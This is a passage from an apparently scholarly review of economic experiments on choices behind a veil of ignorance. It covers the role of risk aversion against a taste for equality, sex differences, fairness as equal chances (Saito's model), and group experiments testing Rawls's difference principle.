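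Suppose someone in the risk task has 12 units at a price of 2 and picks (6, 3), although (10, 1) was also available. Behind the veil, they have 11 units at a price of 1 and pick (10, 1), although (6, 3) was available and would have left 2 units unspent. (10, 1) has the higher average payoff and the wider spread. This person rejected it when only their own payoff was at stake but chose it when a stranger would get the other share, which shows a taste for efficiency. Someone who is more willing behind the veil than in the risk task to accept a lower average for a smaller gap shows a taste for equality.

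Heufer and colleagues looked for both patterns in all 80 choices of each person. They found only the equality pattern in 30 people, only the efficiency pattern in 26, both in 20 and neither in 16. Sorting people by these patterns rarely contradicts sorting them by their average gap. Of the 24 people whose average gap was positive, none showed only the efficiency pattern, and of the 17 whose average gap was negative, one showed only the equality pattern. Of the 51 in the middle, 14 showed only the equality pattern, 15 only the efficiency pattern, 9 both and 13 neither.

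By this count, 76 of the 92 participants (83 percent) had some social preference, but the method treats every small inconsistency as a sign of one. When the researchers allowed for errors worth up to 5 percent of the budget, 13 people still leaned towards equality, 13 towards efficiency and 1 showed both patterns. The other 65 were indistinguishable from egoists. The share of people who care about the stranger's payoff therefore depends heavily on how much error the analysis allows. The balance between the two leanings changes much less, and because they offset each other, they are hidden in the average.

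The estimates of ρ give a similar result. Under expected utility, 26 of the 64 people had significantly different values in the two tasks. Sixteen had higher values behind the veil, which indicates a taste for equality, and 10 had lower ones. When the researchers' model also allowed for people misjudging the odds, the counts were 11 and 9. The introductions to the 2018 and 2022 drafts describe both groups as preferring equality and attach the higher value to the wrong task, but the counts in the body of the 2022 draft make the intended meaning clear.

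Hörisch's participants also moved in both directions. Of the 131 who did both tasks, 35 percent transferred more behind the veil than in the risk task, 21 percent transferred less and 44 percent transferred the same amount. Because participants made only one choice per task, we can't tell whether a difference reflects a preference or a random change of mind. Some people would have changed their answer if they had done the risk task twice, and Hörisch did not ask anyone to repeat it. Her evidence for a taste for equality is that more people moved up than down, which random changes of mind do not easily explain. Her evidence that the 21 percent who transferred less have a taste for efficiency is much weaker.

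Kariv and Zame also found that averages hide a great deal. Their participants' individual preferences ranged from utilitarian to Rawlsian.

### Choosing complete equality

Hörisch's design can directly test the old objection that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, which here means choosing (4, 4). If the objection were right about real people, anyone who picked (4, 4) behind the veil would also pick it in the risk task.

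In the risk task, 7 of 167 participants (4.2 percent) chose (4, 4), compared with 18 of 131 (13.7 percent) behind the veil. Of those 18, Hörisch counts 14 who accepted some risk when they were alone and 3 who chose (4, 4) both times, which leaves one unaccounted for. For most of these people, then, extreme caution was not the reason for choosing equality. She concludes that maximin choices are compatible with any degree of risk aversion if the person cares enough about equality.

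These 14 people are enough to refute a claim about what must be true of everyone who chooses equality, even if one or two of them chose by mistake. But they don't show that maximin is popular. More than twice as many people, 36 of the 131, chose (12, 0) behind the veil, giving up nothing to improve the worse position. That is about 27 percent, only slightly below the 32 percent who chose (12, 0) in the risk task. Low support for maximin is common in paid experiments, though it varies a good deal between studies.

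### Whether the cautious are also the egalitarians

Heufer and colleagues found no evidence in the Xiamen data that people who avoid risk for themselves also dislike inequality, so an experimenter could not rely on people's gambles to guess their views on distribution. They estimated how much each group allocated to the worse outcome in the risk task, depending on the price and the size of the budget. People who leaned towards equality, people who leaned towards efficiency and egoists all behaved much alike in this task, and differed only behind the veil.

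In the abstract of their published article, Heufer and colleagues call the types "unexpectedly independent of risk preferences". Their tests found no statistically significant difference, with p = 0.16 for the first way of sorting people and p = 0.11 for the second. With groups as small as 17 and 24, these results rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

In Hörisch's data, more cautious people tended towards efficiency, but random error can produce that pattern when each person makes a single choice per task. The Xiamen result is more reliable because averaging over 40 choices removes most of that error, which may also be why the relationship doesn't appear there.

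Frignani and Ponti add evidence from a questionnaire. People who had taken more risks in a separate set of lottery questions were less averse to spread, both in the risk task and behind the veil. The researchers also asked about two secretaries of the same age who do the same work, one of whom is faster and more efficient and earns €20 a week more. People who thought this unfair were more averse to spread behind the veil, but not in the risk task. If caution were the only motive behind the veil, their opinion of the secretaries should not have mattered more there than in the risk task. But the effect is small (0.06 on a typical γ of 0.35), and it is one of 18 that the researchers estimated, about one of which would be significant by chance alone.

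### Men and women

Hörisch's results differ sharply by sex. The first three rows give the average number of units passed on:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Known role | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Risk task | 2.72 | 3.69 |
| Veil procedure | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Passed on more behind the veil than in the risk task | 24% | 60% |
| Passed on the same amount | 53% | 22.5% |
| Passed on less | 23% | 17.5% |
| Chose (4, 4) in the risk task | 3.7% | 5.1% |
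| Chose (4, 4) behind the veil | 8.8% | 25.0% |

Women gave more than men in every task, and only women gave significantly more behind the veil than in the risk task (paired test, p = 0.006 for women and p = 0.790 for men). In the 2008 working paper, Hörisch concludes that men choose more equal divisions mostly as insurance, while women also value equality for its own sake.

A significant result for women and a non-significant one for men do not prove that the sexes differ, so we have to test the difference itself. In Hörisch's regression, women's choices rose by 1.31 units more than men's between the risk task and the veil (p = 0.053). This regression treats a person's two choices as unrelated, so it probably understates the evidence. Her percentages imply that 24 women moved up and 7 moved down, while 22 men moved up and 21 moved down. A simple comparison of those counts gives p of about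 0.02. That is reasonable evidence of a difference in Mannheim, but it depends on 40 women, 10 of whom chose (4, 4).

The men's average hardly moved because their changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 91 men, 43 changed their choice, and Hörisch notes that they split almost equally between the two directions. The claim that men mostly want insurance therefore describes the men's average better than it describes individual men.

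The published version puts less weight on sex, which matters to anyone citing the experiment for a sex difference. In its abstract, which appeared in 2010 under the name Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, the author dropped the contrast between men and women and wrote instead that "many subjects" prefer more equal divisions for the sake of equality as well as for insurance.

In Alicante, by contrast, Frignani and Ponti found that women behind the veil were slightly less averse to spread than men, by 0.05, and that women and men did not differ significantly in the risk task. The 0.05 figure is not strictly comparable with Hörisch's result, because it comes from a regression that accounts for people's answers to the lottery questions, on which women had taken fewer risks. The regression therefore compares women with men who gave equally cautious answers, and some of the difference that Hörisch observed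 would disappear in such a comparison.

Other evidence on differences between men and women is also mixed. Frignani and Ponti cite a study by Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues in which people made hypothetical choices between imagined societies and between lotteries. On average, women were more averse to both risk and inequality. Hörisch cites an experiment by James Andreoni and Lise Vesterlund in which women were more generous dictators when giving was expensive and men were more generous when it was cheap. Participants in that experiment knew their roles, but if the same pattern holds behind the veil, a single price of 2 would make women look more egalitarian than they would at other prices. Heufer and colleagues varied the price enough to check this, but their main analysis does not separate men from women.

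### What three student samples can support

The 451 people in these experiments were all university students, and most of them divided sums of a few euros or dollars. The Mannheim participants were 24 years old on average, and almost two thirds of them studied economics or business as a major or minor.

A sample of any kind of student can show that something exists or that a general claim is false, because one clear case is enough. The Mannheim participants who chose (4, 4) only behind the veil show that the choice does not require extreme caution. The Xiamen participants show that an average of zero can result from stable but opposite preferences.

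The proportions found in these experiments may not hold in other samples. If women had made up half of Hörisch's sample instead of about a third, and had chosen as her female participants did, the average gap between the veil and the risk task would have been about 0.70 units instead of 0.41. The balance between equality and efficiency in Xiamen could also be specific to its participants, and Heufer and colleagues warn against extrapolating from their sample to other populations. We can't tell from the three experiments whether Germans, Spaniards and Chinese people differ in their concern for equality, because the procedures, prices and payments varied along with the country.

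Baseline risk aversion also varies between populations. Heufer and colleagues applied the same model of risk to data from two earlier experiments by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues. Assuming expected utility, the median ρ was 0.58 among American students and 1.03 in a representative sample of Dutch adults, compared with 1.04 in the Xiamen risk task. A selfish person with the American median would pass on about 4.5 of Hörisch's 12 units behind the veil, and one with the Xiamen median about 6. Passing on 5 units would therefore suggest a taste for equality if we used the American median, but a taste for efficiency if we used the Xiamen one. Experimenters need to run the risk task on the same people whose veiled choices they want to explain.

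People also differ in how they treat the odds. The researchers estimated that 56 of the 64 Xiamen participants gave the worse draw less weight than an even chance would justify, and that the typical person treated it as having a probability of about 32 percent. The American students treated the two outcomes as equally likely, and the Dutch adults were in between. This optimism distorts estimates of how cautious people are, but it affects the comparison between the tasks less, because nearly all the Xiamen participants were equally optimistic in both.

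Using the method with the general population may also require more data from each person. In Choi and colleagues' two experiments, 81 percent of the American students had a consistency score of at least 0.90, but only 58 percent of the Dutch adults did. Erratic choices widen the margin of error around each person's gap, so a larger share of people with real social preferences would look like egoists in a general population.

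## When a fair draw already counts as fair

The veil procedure hides the chooser's role with a fair draw, which is itself a way of treating people fairly. Behind the veil, (12, 0) gives the chooser and the stranger the same chance of getting 12 units. Someone who thinks that fairness requires only equal chances therefore considers this division fair and picks it because it has the largest total. Someone who doesn't care about inequality picks it too.

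The economist Peter Diamond raised this issue in 1967, in a criticism of Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism. Suppose two people, A and B, have equal claims to an indivisible good. We could give it to A, or we could toss a coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a fair chance. The economist Mark Machina later gave a similar example, in which a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself.

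Expected utility theory does not allow the mother to prefer a coin toss. If she values the two outcomes equally, a toss between them is worth exactly as much as either. *How noise shapes social choice* (2024) notes that the theory therefore rules out choosing a lottery rather than any of its outcomes, except when someone is indifferent between some of them. Defenders of the theory reply that only outcomes matter. Once the coin has landed, one child has the treat and the other has nothing, just as if the mother had picked. If the losing child asks for another toss, the mother's reason for the first seems an equally good reason for a second. Machina answers that she can refuse because the child has already had a fair chance.

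Economists call equality of chances before a draw ex ante fairness, and equality of payoffs after it ex post fairness. Diamond cares whether we give a good to A or toss a coin for it between A and B. Harsanyi's selfish chooser behind the veil is indifferent, because they don't know whether they are A or B and have a half chance of the good either way. In the laboratory the difference between the two options disappears altogether, because the random draw of roles turns even the most one-sided division into a fair coin toss between two people.

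### A weight for equal chances

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combined the two ideas in one formula. It applies Fehr and Schmidt's utility, U, to a gamble in two ways: to the average payoff that each person can expect, and to each possible final division. The value of the gamble is

V = δ × U(average payoffs) + (1 − δ) × average of U(final payoffs)

The weight δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1. A person with a δ of 0 cares only about inequality in final payoffs, as Fehr and Schmidt's model has assumed so far. A person with a δ of 1 is content with any draw that gives both people the same average payoff.

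Behind the veil, suppose the better position gets y and the worse position gets x. Both people can expect (x + y)/2, so there is no gap in average payoffs, and the first U is simply (x + y)/2. After the draw, the chooser is ahead by y − x half of the time and behind by the same amount the other half, which lowers the second term by ½(α + β)(y − x). Weighting the two terms gives

V = ½[(x + y) − (1 − δ)(α + β)(y − x)]

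In the 12-unit pot, every 2 units passed on reduce the total by 1 and the gap by 3. The transfer is worthwhile if three times (1 − δ)(α + β) is more than 1. A risk-neutral person therefore picks (4, 4) only if

(1 − δ)(α + β) > 1/3

With a δ of 0, this is the condition for the veil procedure derived earlier. The table shows how people with very different views can end up with the same product:

| Attitude | α | β | δ | (1 − δ)(α + β) | Choice behind the veil |
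|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to inequality | 0 | 0 | Any | 0 | (12, 0) |
| Slightly averse to unequal payoffs | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 | (12, 0) |
| Strongly averse to inequality, but mostly satisfied by equal chances | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | (12, 0) |
| Moderately averse to unequal payoffs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | (4, 4) |
| Strongly averse to inequality, partly satisfied by equal chances | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (4, 4) |

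Only the product appears in the formula, so two people with the same product make the same veiled choices at every price. More budgets can't tell them apart. The risk task doesn't help either, because it has no second person whose chances could equal the decision maker's.

Choices with known roles do help, because they involve no risk and so don't depend on δ. If the price of transfer is 1, the strongly averse people in the table give half when they know they are the dictator, because their β is above 1/2, while the slightly averse person keeps everything.

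This could explain a puzzle in Frignani and Ponti's results. Their estimates from people who knew their positions imply that α + β is about 0.54, but behind the veil, the presence of a stranger raised the dislike of spread by only about 0.03. In Saito's model, a δ of about 0.94 would reconcile the two figures. The estimates are too imprecise, and the groups too different, to take that number literally, but it suggests that people who dislike being ahead may largely stop minding when both players had the same chance of being ahead.

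Saito (2012) pointed out in an earlier draft, *Social Preferences under Uncertainty*, that a concern for equal chances can also affect choices under the random-dictator procedure. Someone with an α of 0.9, a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.5 picks (4, 4) as a known dictator. Under the random-dictator procedure, if they expect their partner to keep all 12 units, they value keeping all 12 themselves at 1.2, because each player then has an even chance of getting 12. They value picking (4, 4) at −3.4, because it leaves the partner with much better prospects. This person becomes less generous when roles are uncertain, whereas experimenters usually observe the opposite.

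### Giving away the chance of a prize

Experimenters have tested whether people value equal chances for their own sake by letting dictators divide the chances of winning a prize between themselves and a stranger. If only one person can win, final payoffs are always unequal. A dictator who judges only final payoffs, and would rather win than see the stranger win, keeps all the chances.

Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, compared how dictators shared chances when only one of two people could win a prize and when each person had a separate draw. A substantial fraction of dictators gave away chances even when the other person's success meant their own failure, but they gave less in that case than in the others. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Social decisions under risk. Evidence from the probabilistic dictator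 game* (2008), dictators hardly ever gave enough to equalise the average payoffs.

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, published in 2013, ran the most detailed of these comparisons. They paired 152 students at the University of Maryland, so that 76 acted as dictators. Each dictator divided 100 tokens in several tasks, and the researchers paid one task at random, with 100 units of experimental money worth $10. In five of the tasks, a given number of tokens produced the same average payoffs:

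| What the tokens are worth | Average given | Gave nothing | Gave half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for both | 21.1 | 50% | 22% |
| Money for the dictator, a chance of $10 for the recipient | 15.6 | 49% | 12% |
| Money for the dictator, a chance of $5 for the recipient | 15.4 | 39% | 12% |
| Chances of one $10 prize that only one person can win | 18.2 | 57% | 16% |
| Chances of $10 for each person, drawn separately | 16.3 | 54% | 16% |

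When only one person could win, 33 of the 76 dictators (43 percent) gave away some of their chances. This is strong evidence against the view that people judge only final payoffs. The evidence is weaker against the view that people compare only average payoffs. If they did, they should give the same amount in all five tasks, but dictators gave about 5.5 fewer tokens when only the recipient faced risk than when tokens were money. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level for the $10 prize but only at 10 percent for the $5 prize.

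Krawczyk and Le Lec criticised this second conclusion in a 2016 comment, also titled *Dictating the Risk*. They pointed out that the most relevant treatments did not differ significantly, that the argument assumes risk-neutral participants, and that some tasks revealed more about the dictator's choice than others. Recipients who win nothing in a lottery can't tell whether the dictator was mean or they were unlucky, and Brock and colleagues acknowledge that some dictators may have hidden behind this.

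Saito's formula explains why people share chances, but not how much they share. It predicts that a dictator gives either half of the chances or none. Of the 33 dictators who gave some, only 12 gave half, while 15 gave less and 6 gave more.

The formula also links this task to choices behind the veil. If α is larger than β, a dictator gives away half of the chances when δ is at least (1 + α − β)/(α + β), which is 0.875 for an α of 1 and a β of 0.6. This means that (1 − δ)(α + β) is at most 2β − 1 for such a dictator. With a β of 0.6, that limit is 0.2, which is below the 1/3 needed to choose (4, 4). Unless β is above 2/3, everyone in the model who gives a stranger half the chance of a prize therefore picks (12, 0) behind the veil at a price of 2. These are the people who care most about equal chances, but they make the same choice as someone who doesn't care about inequality.

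People on the receiving end also accept fair draws. *Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2005) used games in which one player proposes an outcome and the other can reject it. The working paper, *Fair Procedures. Evidence from Games Involving Lotteries*, reports that responders accepted and rejected offers in similar patterns whether the proposer could offer an equal allocation or an unbiased lottery. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels also found that a lottery had to be unbiased to count as fair.

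### When one person bears the risk

In *Giving in the Face of Risk*, Cettolin, Riedl and Tran (2016) asked whether dictators still share when the money they give or keep is risky. They recruited 298 students in Maastricht. Almost every pair earned the maximum of €16 by positioning sliders on a screen, and one of the two then divided the money. In one experiment, the recipient's share was risky, but its average value equalled the amount given. In the riskiest version, the recipient had a 20 percent chance of getting five times the gift and otherwise got nothing. In the other experiment, the dictator's share was risky in the same way.

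Dictators gave an average of €3.70 when the recipient faced no risk, between €3.69 and €4.25 under moderate risk, and €3.00 under the most extreme risk, which was significantly less than in every other case. Equal splits fell from 23 percent to 6 percent. When the dictator's own share was risky, the average gift showed no clear pattern, but equal splits fell from 30 percent to 15 percent as soon as there was any risk. Someone concerned only with average payoffs would have given the same throughout. The drop in equal splits suggests that part of their appeal is that both people end up with the same amount.

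Cettolin and colleagues also measured risk aversion with separate lotteries. More risk-averse dictators gave more in the experiment where the recipient bore the risk and less in the one where the dictator did, which looks like compensation for risk. But the same pattern appeared in a riskless division that both experiments included. The surrounding risky problems may have influenced the riskless choice, or the pattern may partly be due to chance.

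Saito's formula leaves out risk aversion, so the researchers combined it with a curved utility function for money. This version fitted their data well when the recipient bore the risk but poorly when the dictator did.

### Sharing one fortune or having opposite ones

For *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024) studied 320 adults from 20 villages in eastern Uganda rather than students in a laboratory. Participants earned an average of about $4, almost three days' local pay. They chose among eight options, from 7,000 shillings for certain to a coin toss between 22,000 and nothing. At nearly every step, adding 1,000 to the lower payoff takes 2,000 from the higher one, so the price is 2, as in Hörisch's pot.

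Participants first chose for themselves alone, then for themselves and an anonymous partner. In the second case, a single draw sometimes gave both people the same result and sometimes gave them opposite results. Choosing under a draw with opposite results is a veil procedure. The draw that gives both people the same result is the control suggested earlier for caution with another person's money.

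Of the 319 people analysed, 41 percent took more risk when fortunes were opposite than when they were shared, 33 percent took less and 26 percent took the same amount. The researchers call the first group inequality seeking. This group resembles the efficiency-leaning students in Xiamen, but the researchers suggest a different motive. If people share their gains, an opposite draw guarantees that there will be something to share.

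These percentages don't show that people have fixed types. If everyone had chosen at random, about 44 percent would have moved in each direction and 12.5 percent would not have moved at all. The researchers can reject purely random choice, but only a slim majority fell into the same group when they chose again with a different partner.

The veil's apparent effect depends on the baseline. On a scale from 0 (riskiest) to 7 (safest), people averaged 3.50 when choosing alone, 4.02 when fortunes were shared and 3.67 behind the veil, where fortunes were opposite. People were therefore slightly more careful behind the veil than when choosing alone, which an experimenter might interpret as a mild taste for equality, but bolder than when fortunes were shared. The difference from shared fortunes disappeared when people chose again with a new partner. Everyone chose alone first, so order effects may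 have contributed to the difference from choosing alone.

The 83 people who took the same risk either way could be indifferent to inequality or satisfied with equal chances, the same ambiguity as in the veil procedure. Clist and colleagues checked whether these people had also made the same choice when alone. Forty had, so they estimate that at most half of this group ignore the partner completely. They call the estimate imprecise because people may choose more cautiously for a partner without having any view about equal chances.

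In *Sharing or gambling?* (Kocher, Krawczyk and Le Lec, 2013), participants could share a prize or let a random device award all of it to one person. They were relatively risk seeking when in a weaker position than the other person and risk averse when in a stronger one. This is another reason to distrust measures of risk aversion taken from choices that involve no one else.

Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, collected far more choices from each person. Participants divided money without risk, took risks in which both people did well or badly together, took the same risks with one person doing well when the other did badly, and divided chances between two fixed outcomes. They faced 50 budgets in each of the first three tasks and 28 in the last. People chose the safe option over 50 percent more often in the third task than in the second,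 so unequal payoffs mattered to them. Yet 50 to 60 percent consistently sought equal chances.

These results challenge one prediction of Saito's formula. Because δ reduces the weight on unequal payoffs, people who care more about equal chances should tolerate more risk, but Feldman and López Vargas found no evidence that they do. In their model, a person dislikes unequal payoffs and, separately, any difference between the two people's prospects. Behind the veil the prospects are identical, so even a strong concern for equal chances doesn't push anyone towards (12, 0). If they are right, a veiled choice is better evidence of how much someone dislikes unequal payoffs than Saito's formula implies. It still can't distinguish someone who cares only about equal chances from someone who doesn't care about inequality.

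### Treatments that separate the two

The simplest addition is to let the participant, after the veiled choice, set each person's odds of winning a prize that only one of the two can receive. Someone indifferent to inequality keeps the whole chance of winning, while someone who values equal chances strongly enough gives the other person some of it.

Another option is to let people revise the division after the draw. If (12, 0) was the choice, whoever receives the 12 units may now pass some on. A winner who passes nothing on could be selfish or could think that the draw has settled the matter, so the experimenter needs a comparison in which the draw was unfair, for example with a 95 percent chance of winning for one person. The final payoffs are the same, and only the chances differ. At a price of 1, the predictions are:

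| | Indifferent to inequality | Satisfied by equal chances | Averse to unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the chances of one prize | Keeps all | Gives some | Keeps all |
| Wins after a fair draw | Passes nothing on | Passes nothing on | Passes some on |
| Wins after a 95 percent chance | Passes nothing on | Passes some on | Passes some on |

The predictions for the middle column assume that people reason like Machina's mother and let a lost chance count. If we instead apply Saito's formula again after the draw, no risk remains and δ drops out, so anyone with a high β would pass money on, however fair the draw was. The experiment would show which assumption describes people better. The experimenter should announce the chance to revise only after the first choice, because otherwise someone who dislikes unequal payoffs might pick (12, 0) and plan to correct it later.

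Akbas, Ariely and Yuksel (2018) let both the people involved and outside observers redistribute earnings after risky choices, and varied whether the earners had equal opportunities and whether they could choose their own risks. Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) found that many participants favoured some redistribution after the outcomes were known, but most decision-makers considered only the opportunities people had beforehand. The inequalities in that experiment followed from the participants' own decisions about risk. Behind the veil, a stranger who ends up with nothing has made no decision, so support for leaving the loser with nothing might well be lower.

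## When the money is earned or a group decides

In most experiments so far, the money was a windfall and one person decided how to divide it. Outside the laboratory, people usually divide money that someone has worked for, and they often have to agree on the rules. Earned money gives people behind the veil another reason to accept unequal shares, since they may think whoever produced more should get more. When a group decides, the outcome also depends on how its members reach agreement.

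### Dividing a prize after a test of skill

In an early experiment, *Effects of knowledge of self‐interest and social relationship*, Curtis (1979) led participants to like or dislike another person. After a game, some participants learned that they had the high score, some learned that they had the low score, and others did not learn which score was theirs. According to Hörisch, the game tested motor skill, and participants then divided $3 between the high and the low scorer. She reports that 13 percent of those who knew their score chose in line with maximin, compared with 52 percent of those who did not.

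The 52 percent figure overstates the support for Rawls. The $3 was a fixed sum, so maximin here means the equal split, which risk-averse people choose too. Rawls's principle differs from equality only when an unequal division would leave both people better off. When Curtis let participants increase the total by departing from the split they thought most equitable, most did. She concludes that few followed the Rawlsian principle of accepting inequality only when everyone gains from it.

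Participants generally gave more to the better performer. Those who didn't know their own score still did so unless they liked the other person. Low scorers ignored performance if they disliked the other person, as self-interest would predict.

### Taxing earnings that nobody knows yet

In an experiment at UCLA, groups of students answered questions on subjects from mathematics to sports trivia. The computer drew a different rate of pay per correct answer for each person, so earnings depended on both skill and luck. Each student also proposed a rate of redistribution, p, between 0 and 1. The experimenter picked one proposal at random, took that fraction of everyone's earnings and shared it out equally. Someone who earned e in a group with an average of m therefore received

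(1 − p)e + pm

A student who earns 12 tokens in a group that averages 8 ends up with 11 tokens at a rate of 0.25 and 8 at a rate of 1. Forty-three students proposed a rate before they knew the type of question, their pay per answer or their score. Another 43 proposed one after seeing everyone's earnings.

| | Before earnings were known | After earnings were known |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate proposed | 0.40 | 0.50 |
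| Median rate proposed | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Proposed no redistribution | Under 15% | Almost 35% |
| Proposed complete redistribution | Under 10% | Just over 30% |

Once participants knew their earnings, over 70 percent of those above the average proposed no redistribution, and almost 60 percent of those below it proposed complete redistribution. The experimenter concluded that most of the support for redistribution behind the veil was a form of insurance.

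That conclusion is doubtful. As in the 12-unit pot, the same person can keep everything when they know they are ahead and still want equality behind the veil, so selfish choices when earnings are known don't reveal why people choose as they do behind the veil. Pure insurance should also have produced higher rates. Redistribution didn't reduce total earnings, so a student who expected to do as well as everyone else could expect the average whatever the rate. Any such student who was even slightly risk averse should have proposed complete redistribution, but fewer than 10 percent of students did. Perhaps the students expected to beat the average, or thought that people should keep part of what they earn. A matching risk task would help separate these explanations, because overconfidence would affect both tasks, while a belief about what other people deserve would affect only the group version.

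The experimenter also tested whether working for the money affected students' proposals. Thirty-five others received random amounts without answering any questions, and their proposals were statistically indistinguishable from those of the students who knew what they had earned. But in four-person dictator games in Oxford and Cape Town, Barr, Burns and colleagues (2011) found that better-off people, though not poorer people, took more account of what others had started with when those others had earned it.

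Talking had a clearer effect in another version, where 40 students could chat anonymously for five minutes after seeing their earnings. Proposals of no redistribution fell from almost 35 percent to about 15 percent, and proposals of exactly 0.5 rose from about 5 percent to over 25 percent. Proposals of complete redistribution stayed at just over 30 percent, so the conversation seems to have changed the proposals of high earners but not those of low earners.

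### A claim made before the work

Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020), in *Does impartial reasoning matter in economic decisions?*, expected a veil of ignorance to make people fairer with money they had produced together. Pairs of students in Granada earned €0.20 for each word they encoded. A random draw gave one member of each pair six minutes to work and the other ten. Each then claimed a percentage of the pair's total, which could include money their partner had earned, and another draw decided whose claim counted.

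Before the minutes were drawn, half of the 160 students also stated what percentage they thought they should claim. This answer did not bind them. The researchers expected that being asked would remind students that the extra minutes were luck, so that people with ten minutes would claim less and people with six would claim more.

| | Six minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Own share of the words encoded | 37% | 63% |
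| Final claim, without the early question | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Claim stated before the minutes were drawn | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| Final claim, after the early question | 74.0% | 85.75% |

Students with six minutes claimed about the same whether or not they were asked the early question, while those with ten minutes claimed more if they were asked it. Marcon and colleagues conclude that imagining a choice behind the veil is not enough to make people behave fairly. They suggest that participants generally accepted that a roughly equal split was more justified but did not act on it. The early answers don't support this, since even in those, students claimed about three quarters of the money.

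A simpler explanation is that the early question did not put anyone behind a veil in the relevant sense. Students did not know how many minutes they would get, but they knew that the percentage they named would go to them, so a selfish student could claim everything without risking the smaller share. This is the random-dictator procedure with added uncertainty about who will produce more. A veil procedure would have asked how much the person with ten minutes and the person with six should each get, and then carried out the answer.

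The apparent backfire among people with ten minutes is also weak evidence. Before anyone knew their minutes, the students who later drew ten already claimed 6 points more than those who later drew six. That gap can only be due to chance, and it probably accounts for part of the difference in final claims. The firmer result is that students raised their claims by about 6 points after drawing ten minutes.

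Marcon and colleagues contrast their result with experiments in which an actual agreement made behind the veil influenced how people behaved afterwards.

### Groups that must agree

The best-known experiments of this kind tested Rawls's prediction that people behind the veil would unanimously choose the difference principle. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, reported the first results. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, extended the work to 98 groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The basic procedure had five steps:

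1. The students read about four principles and ranked them. The principles were to maximise the lowest income (the floor), to maximise the average income, to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and to maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest.
2. Each student had to pass a test on the principles.
3. Each student chose a principle in four practice situations. They drew a slip that assigned them an income class and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what the other principles would have paid.
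4. The group discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average. Students could propose principles of their own. In North America the discussion ended only when everyone agreed to end it.
5. The group voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters drew one of the income distributions that fitted the principle and assigned the students to its classes at random. Otherwise, they drew from all the distributions.

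The students did not know which distributions were available for the group decision. The instructions included a sample problem with these four distributions, where the averages assume that all five income classes are the same size:

| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
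| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Maximising the average selects distribution 1, and maximising the floor selects distribution 4. Maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum of $13,000 selects distribution 3, which gives the poorest class $2,000 more than distribution 1 and lowers the average by only $400. Distribution 4 gives the poorest another $1,000 but lowers the average by a further $3,000.

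According to Hörisch, no group in the 1987 article chose to maximise the floor. Of the 81 groups in the larger set that chose a principle, 63 (78 percent) chose a guaranteed minimum, ten chose to maximise the average, and one chose to maximise the floor. Every group that had to be unanimous agreed on a principle, except seven in Poland, where the experimenters called a vote after five minutes and did not let the groups resume discussion.

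Students in the recorded discussions wanted to protect people at the bottom without removing the incentive to work. One hoped to become rich, but without "the feeling that there are people hungry."

### Objections to the group experiments

Critics of the original design suspected that its references to justice encouraged students to give the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore ran a version that described the task as a committee choosing rules for distributing money. Because critics also worried that the stakes were too low, they ran other versions with lower floors and higher top incomes, or with a $40 credit from which students could only lose. These groups are among the 81, so none of the changes could have made maximin popular. But even the largest stakes were far below a lifetime's income, and in the sample problem the best and worst floors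 differed by only 30 cents.

Another objection is that the students, unlike Rawls's parties, knew who they were, so their politics, class and expected careers may have influenced their choices. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that students in communist Poland and in North America differed in their attitudes and economic aspirations but chose similar principles. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one culture, although all the participants were university students.

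Caution doesn't seem to explain the choices either. In the 1987 experiments, the researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from the prices they put on lottery tickets. The only significant correlation with support for the principles was weak (0.167) and unexpected, since students who were more willing to take risks gave slightly more support to maximising the floor.

The popularity of a guaranteed minimum is hard to interpret because each group could set the minimum at any level. A very low minimum amounts to maximising the average, and the highest possible minimum amounts to maximin. North American groups set it at about $10,300 to $11,300 on average, and Polish groups at about $19,700. In the sample problem, a minimum of $11,000 rules nothing out, so the group would get the distribution with the highest average. In one of the practice situations, the same minimum would have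 given the poorest class $12,000, compared with $6,000 from maximising the average and $13,000 from maximin. The same vote can therefore lead to a result close to Harsanyi's or Rawls's, depending on which distributions are available.

A unanimity rule also favours a principle that people can adjust. Someone who wants a high minimum and someone who wants none can settle on a figure in between, but supporters of maximin have no such figure to negotiate. The blog Darwinian Conservatism (2014) notes that Rawls later accepted a guaranteed minimum as part of another reasonable conception of liberal justice, though he still preferred the difference principle.

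### Living with the agreed rule

In 28 of the groups, Frohlich and Oppenheimer had students earn their money after the principle was settled. The students did not know what the task would be when they chose a principle. They corrected spelling mistakes in difficult sociological texts for three rounds. Pay rose steeply with performance. Finding four errors earned $1, and finding ten earned $13. The experimenters then taxed the higher earners in proportion to their earnings to bring everyone up to the minimum.

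Support for a guaranteed minimum barely changed once people had paid the tax or received the transfers. Of 105 students, 68 ranked it first before the work and 66 afterwards. Both taxpayers and recipients ended slightly more satisfied than they began. However, students paid nothing to give these ratings, and a low minimum requires little tax.

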